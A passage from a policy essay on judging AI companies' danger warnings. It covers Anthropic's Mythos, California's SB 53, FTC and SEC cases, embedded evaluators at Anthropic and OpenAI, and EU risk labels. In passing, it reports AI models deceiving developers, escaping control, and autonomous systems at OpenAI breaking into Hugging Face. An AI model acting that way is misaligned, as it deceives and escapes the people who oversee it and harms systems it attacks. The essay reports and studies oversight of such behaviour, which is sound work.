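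Critics can also claim more than these checks support. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the launch "a fantastic PR move", complained that the press had "uncritically parroted" Anthropic, and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. His complaint about withheld details is strong, but without those details outsiders can neither confirm nor refute the claim about Mythos.

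### When the doubter is wrong

An outsider can ask whether the company published the details that wouldn't help an attacker and let an independent expert see the rest. A lack of published detail alone doesn't show that a warning is false, because some dangers, such as Anthropic's unfixed flaws, can't be demonstrated in public without making them worse.

Doubting a warning can also do harm, and how much depends on the decision at hand. Suppose a hospital could bring forward its software updates for £50,000 and so prevent a break-in that would cost it £1 million. If the break-in will happen whenever the warning is true, the updates are worth paying for once the warning has more than a 5 per cent chance of being true. The 27 per cent chance assigned to a self-interested warning is more than enough to justify the updates, but much too low for a newspaper to print the danger as fact or for an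 investor to pay double for the company's shares.

Past false alarms can reasonably lower a person's starting estimate. Someone who remembers GPT-2 might think that one model in ten is a real leap, rather than one in five. After the same warning and the same successful independent test, that person should still put the chance of a real leap at about 57 per cent. Only someone who had already decided that every warning was hype would not change their estimate. The Decoder suggested that everyone would know for sure once models like Mythos reached the public and people's computers either broke or didn't. Waiting to find out risks the damage, and it is also an unreliable test, because good safeguards and quick repairs could prevent the damage even if the warning was true.

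Fox makes the strongest case against habitual disbelief. For years, people dismissed the growing hacking skills of AI models as "just benchmarks" or pointed to the lack of real-world harm. Fox observes that this reasoning sounds defensible "right until the point when it doesn't". He worries that it may fail in the same way for biological weapons, with consequences that nobody can patch. He is right that the absence of harm so far is poor evidence about a model that can do something new. But his argument cannot show which models will have new abilities, so it supports more testing rather than belief in every warning.

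Rob Wiblin made a video about Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, and critics called the video alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he replied that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities. Few commentators publicly put a number on their doubts. But the question combined two abilities. When Epoch AI separated them in June, it found a clear jump in building exploits, but it was unclear whether there was one in finding flaws. Wiblin's critics and defenders could have avoided part of the argument by estimating each ability separately.

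## What can regulators do about exaggerated warnings?

Regulators can already punish some exaggerated warnings, but American law mainly covers claims made to buyers and investors, and California's new rule on statements about AI risk is narrow. A regulator must also show that a warning was exaggerated, and the company usually holds the evidence. Better access to that evidence would probably help more than bigger fines. Governments can also word their own danger labels so that they are less useful as advertising.

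### California's ban on false statements about risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. The wording doesn't limit the ban to statements that understate a risk, so it also covers invented dangers.

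The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than a billion dollars' worth of property. The model must also either give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its controllers. OpenAI's fears about fake news written by GPT-2 would not have qualified. Much of Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview concerned hostile people using the model, and the definition may also exclude attacks that a person directs.

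The act also partly accounts for marginal risk. It does not count danger from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, so a company could break the law by warning of a catastrophe that its model could cause only by repeating information found in library books. But information available only from other general-purpose AI models still counts, so a company can truthfully warn of a catastrophic risk even if a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers.

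The penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can sue, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $1 million every eight minutes.

The same amendments added an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If the act applied to Halden, the invented lock firm, and its program turned out to be harmless, the sales manager who made up the danger as a slogan would have no defence. The engineers who became alarmed after testing one old lock acted in good faith, but a court might well ask why they did not test a second.

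The act gives way to any federal law that overrides it. Its future is also uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models.

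### Claims made to buyers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and it expects advertisers to have evidence before they make a factual claim. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. The FTC finalized the order in February 2025, and such orders normally last 20 years.

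The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, has brought similar cases. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not.

All three companies had boasted about what their products could do. Falsely calling a product dangerous is much the same boast, but using these laws against an exaggerated warning would probably be new. The FTC would also struggle to act against a warning about a withheld product. Because nobody can buy the product, the agency would have to show that the warning helped sell the company's other products.

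| Rule | What it forbids | Does honest belief excuse the speaker? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | False or misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | California's attorney general |
| FTC Act | Misleading claims that matter to customers | No | FTC |
| Rule 10b-5, the main securities fraud rule | False or misleading statements that matter to people trading a company's securities | Usually, because the speaker must have known or been reckless | SEC, prosecutors and investors |
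| Securities Act, section 11 | False statements or missing facts in the document that registers shares for sale | Not for the company's statements of fact, but a sincere opinion has some protection | Investors |

The last rule became relevant to Anthropic when it went public in November 2026. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. By that reasoning, a company that tells investors it believes its model could cause a disaster should not hide test results that suggest otherwise.

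### Should a false alarm cost as much as a cover-up?

Existing laws differ in how they treat silence. SB 53 bans misleading statements, whether they overstate or understate risk, but it also targets concealment by making large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and report serious incidents within 15 days. Securities law is easier on silence. In a 2024 case against Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements over silence alone. The silence must have made a statement misleading.

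The best reason to treat overstating and understating a danger alike is that companies would otherwise learn to exaggerate. If regulators can fine a company for understating a danger but never for overstating one, its lawyers will advise it to warn about everything. Warnings would then be even less informative than they are now. False alarms also cost other people money, and the company that raised them may profit.

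Equal fines for raising a false alarm and hiding a real danger could discourage honest warnings. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model could do serious harm, and a regulator would fine it $1 million for either mistake. Warning would cost the company an average of $700,000 in fines and keeping quiet would cost $300,000, so it would keep quiet. The fine for hiding a danger would have to be more than about 2.3 times the fine for a false alarm to make warning cheaper.

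SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem because it penalises misleading statements, not wrong guesses. A company that announces a 30 per cent chance of danger and gives its reasons has told the truth, even if the danger turns out not to be real. But the ban also covers statements outside official documents, so it could apply to an engineer's answer in an interview, and cautious lawyers may tell engineers not to give interviews. The good-faith exception should protect most of them in court, but it won't prevent an investigation.

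The US Constitution also limits what regulators can do. The government has wide power to stop misleading advertisements, but in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, holding that a statement does not lose all protection just because it is false. Courts would probably give an essay about the future of humanity more protection than a sales page.

Regulators would do best to leave forecasts alone and check statements of fact. A forecast such as "Rogue AI could seize the internet" is an opinion that nobody can test in time. But if a company says "We have found thousands of serious flaws", it should be able to show how many it had checked when it said so. A regulator could punish a false claim of that kind without discouraging anyone from voicing worries. The penalty for hiding a known danger should still be heavier, because people can't protect themselves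 from a danger they haven't heard about.

### Getting evidence without relying on the company

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they know the most about their models. In return, they must disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Experts with no ties to the companies may be hard to find, as one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

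California also learns less than it might seem to. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a regular summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, but the public cannot see it. Companies generally have to report an incident only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found that the law did not cover a break-in by OpenAI's models. Even a break-in that hurts nobody can be excellent evidence of whether a company's warnings are accurate.

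Employees could help regulators by reporting exaggerated warnings. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage serious risks if they tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the act, which would include inventing a catastrophic danger. Marketing staff lack that protection and must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive people, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, for example, happened much earlier in development.

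Anthropic gave internal access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. A Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove a few categories of information, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

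METR had already shown that it would contradict Anthropic. In May it said that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026). In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document Anthropic put the figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic is often accused of exaggerating, but here it chose the less alarming description.

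METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. A regulator who had read only the public report would not have known there was doubt about whether the models had crossed it.

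The public still could not check most of METR's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that assessment, a much broader right than the one it announced for the six embedded staff. Earlier in the year, removals had hardly affected the conclusions of METR's study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

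Anthropic's reason is plausible, since the evidence concerned how it speeds up its research. But readers are left with METR's verdict and little of the evidence behind it. A company could quote a favourable verdict in its publicity, and critics would have little to examine.

OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. In September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the research nonprofit Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an unapproved OpenAI employee approaches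 Apollo Research's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the voluntary programme but thought the company appeared to be retreating from Altman's pledge.

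Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December, and Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for the removal of any non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that most worry some of OpenAI's staff. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

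Two changes would make these reports more useful to regulators. A government office with security clearance could receive the full version when the company's board does, so that companies could keep secrets from competitors but not from officials. The company could also have a fixed number of days to object before publication. OpenAI's protocols include a waiting period for responsible disclosure, which makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. But a long wait after a dramatic announcement leaves the company's version unchallenged while investors and journalists are most attentive.

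In the meantime, evaluators can at least publish the conditions they work under. Apollo Research, whose team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, secured the right to explain the limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will list the access it asked for and the access OpenAI refused.

More access will not settle every dispute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. California has begun work on standards for the auditors themselves, which the governor's office describes as the first in the country (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

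### The secret American review

The federal government can get more direct evidence through its voluntary pre-release review, in which government testers try the model themselves. A company's marketing has no influence over what they find.

The public gets little benefit from this, because the government was still keeping the rules secret in November. Some secrecy is reasonable, since published test questions would let developers train their models to pass, and a list of feared attacks might inspire someone to try one. But officials could publish which abilities they test, which models qualify and how long a review takes, just as schools publish the syllabus and the pass mark while keeping exam papers secret.

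A secret review can work as an advertisement. A company could hint that its model was powerful enough to interest the government, and outsiders would not know how many weaker models had undergone the same review. If the government published a short result for every model it tested, as Britain's AI Security Institute does for some, the hint would be much less effective.

### Labels that inform without advertising

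The best-known official label for AI models is "systemic risk", which the European Union's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

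The label has some good features. Anyone can read the criteria, and a developer can argue that its model does not deserve the label despite its size. The Commission must publish a list of the labelled models and can change the threshold as technology improves. If the Commission designated a model individually, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

But the amount of computing is as crude a measure as the speed limit that caught Apple's G4. California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations is presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but does not count as a frontier model in California.

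There is no well-known case of a company boasting about the EU class as Apple boasted about the export rules. The class is not exclusive enough to impress buyers, since Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025. "Systemic risk" also suggests financial failure more than computing power, and the class brings regulatory burdens in the market where the company would be advertising it. Companies have instead publicised their good behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in July 2025 that they would sign the EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter applies only to developers of models in this class. Signing may therefore suggest that a company builds such models, but the announcements were about responsibility.

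A label should also expire unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. The EU class has no expiry date. SB 53 comes closer by requiring the state's technology department to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify which models qualify. But the department can only make recommendations, so an outdated definition stays in force until lawmakers act.

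Expiry dates have risks too, because companies would lobby at every renewal and a busy regulator might let a necessary restriction lapse. When a label is based on a company's lead, the right period depends on how quickly others catch up. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so such a label would need a review about twice a year. A label given because a model can help with nerve agents could last much longer, since the danger does not shrink when a second company's model can give the same help.

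Officials can also describe restrictions in duller words. "Ten days' notice required for sales to 50 countries" sums up how the 1990s computer rule treated G4 sales to civilians, and it would have been hard to use in an advertisement. An official danger label could also carry a disclaimer like the one in an American prospectus, which must say that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares. That disclaimer discourages companies from presenting registration as an endorsement. The label's version could state that the restriction is not a judgement of the product's quality. A government could not easily forbid a company to mention a real restriction, but it could require the company to print that sentence beside the claim.
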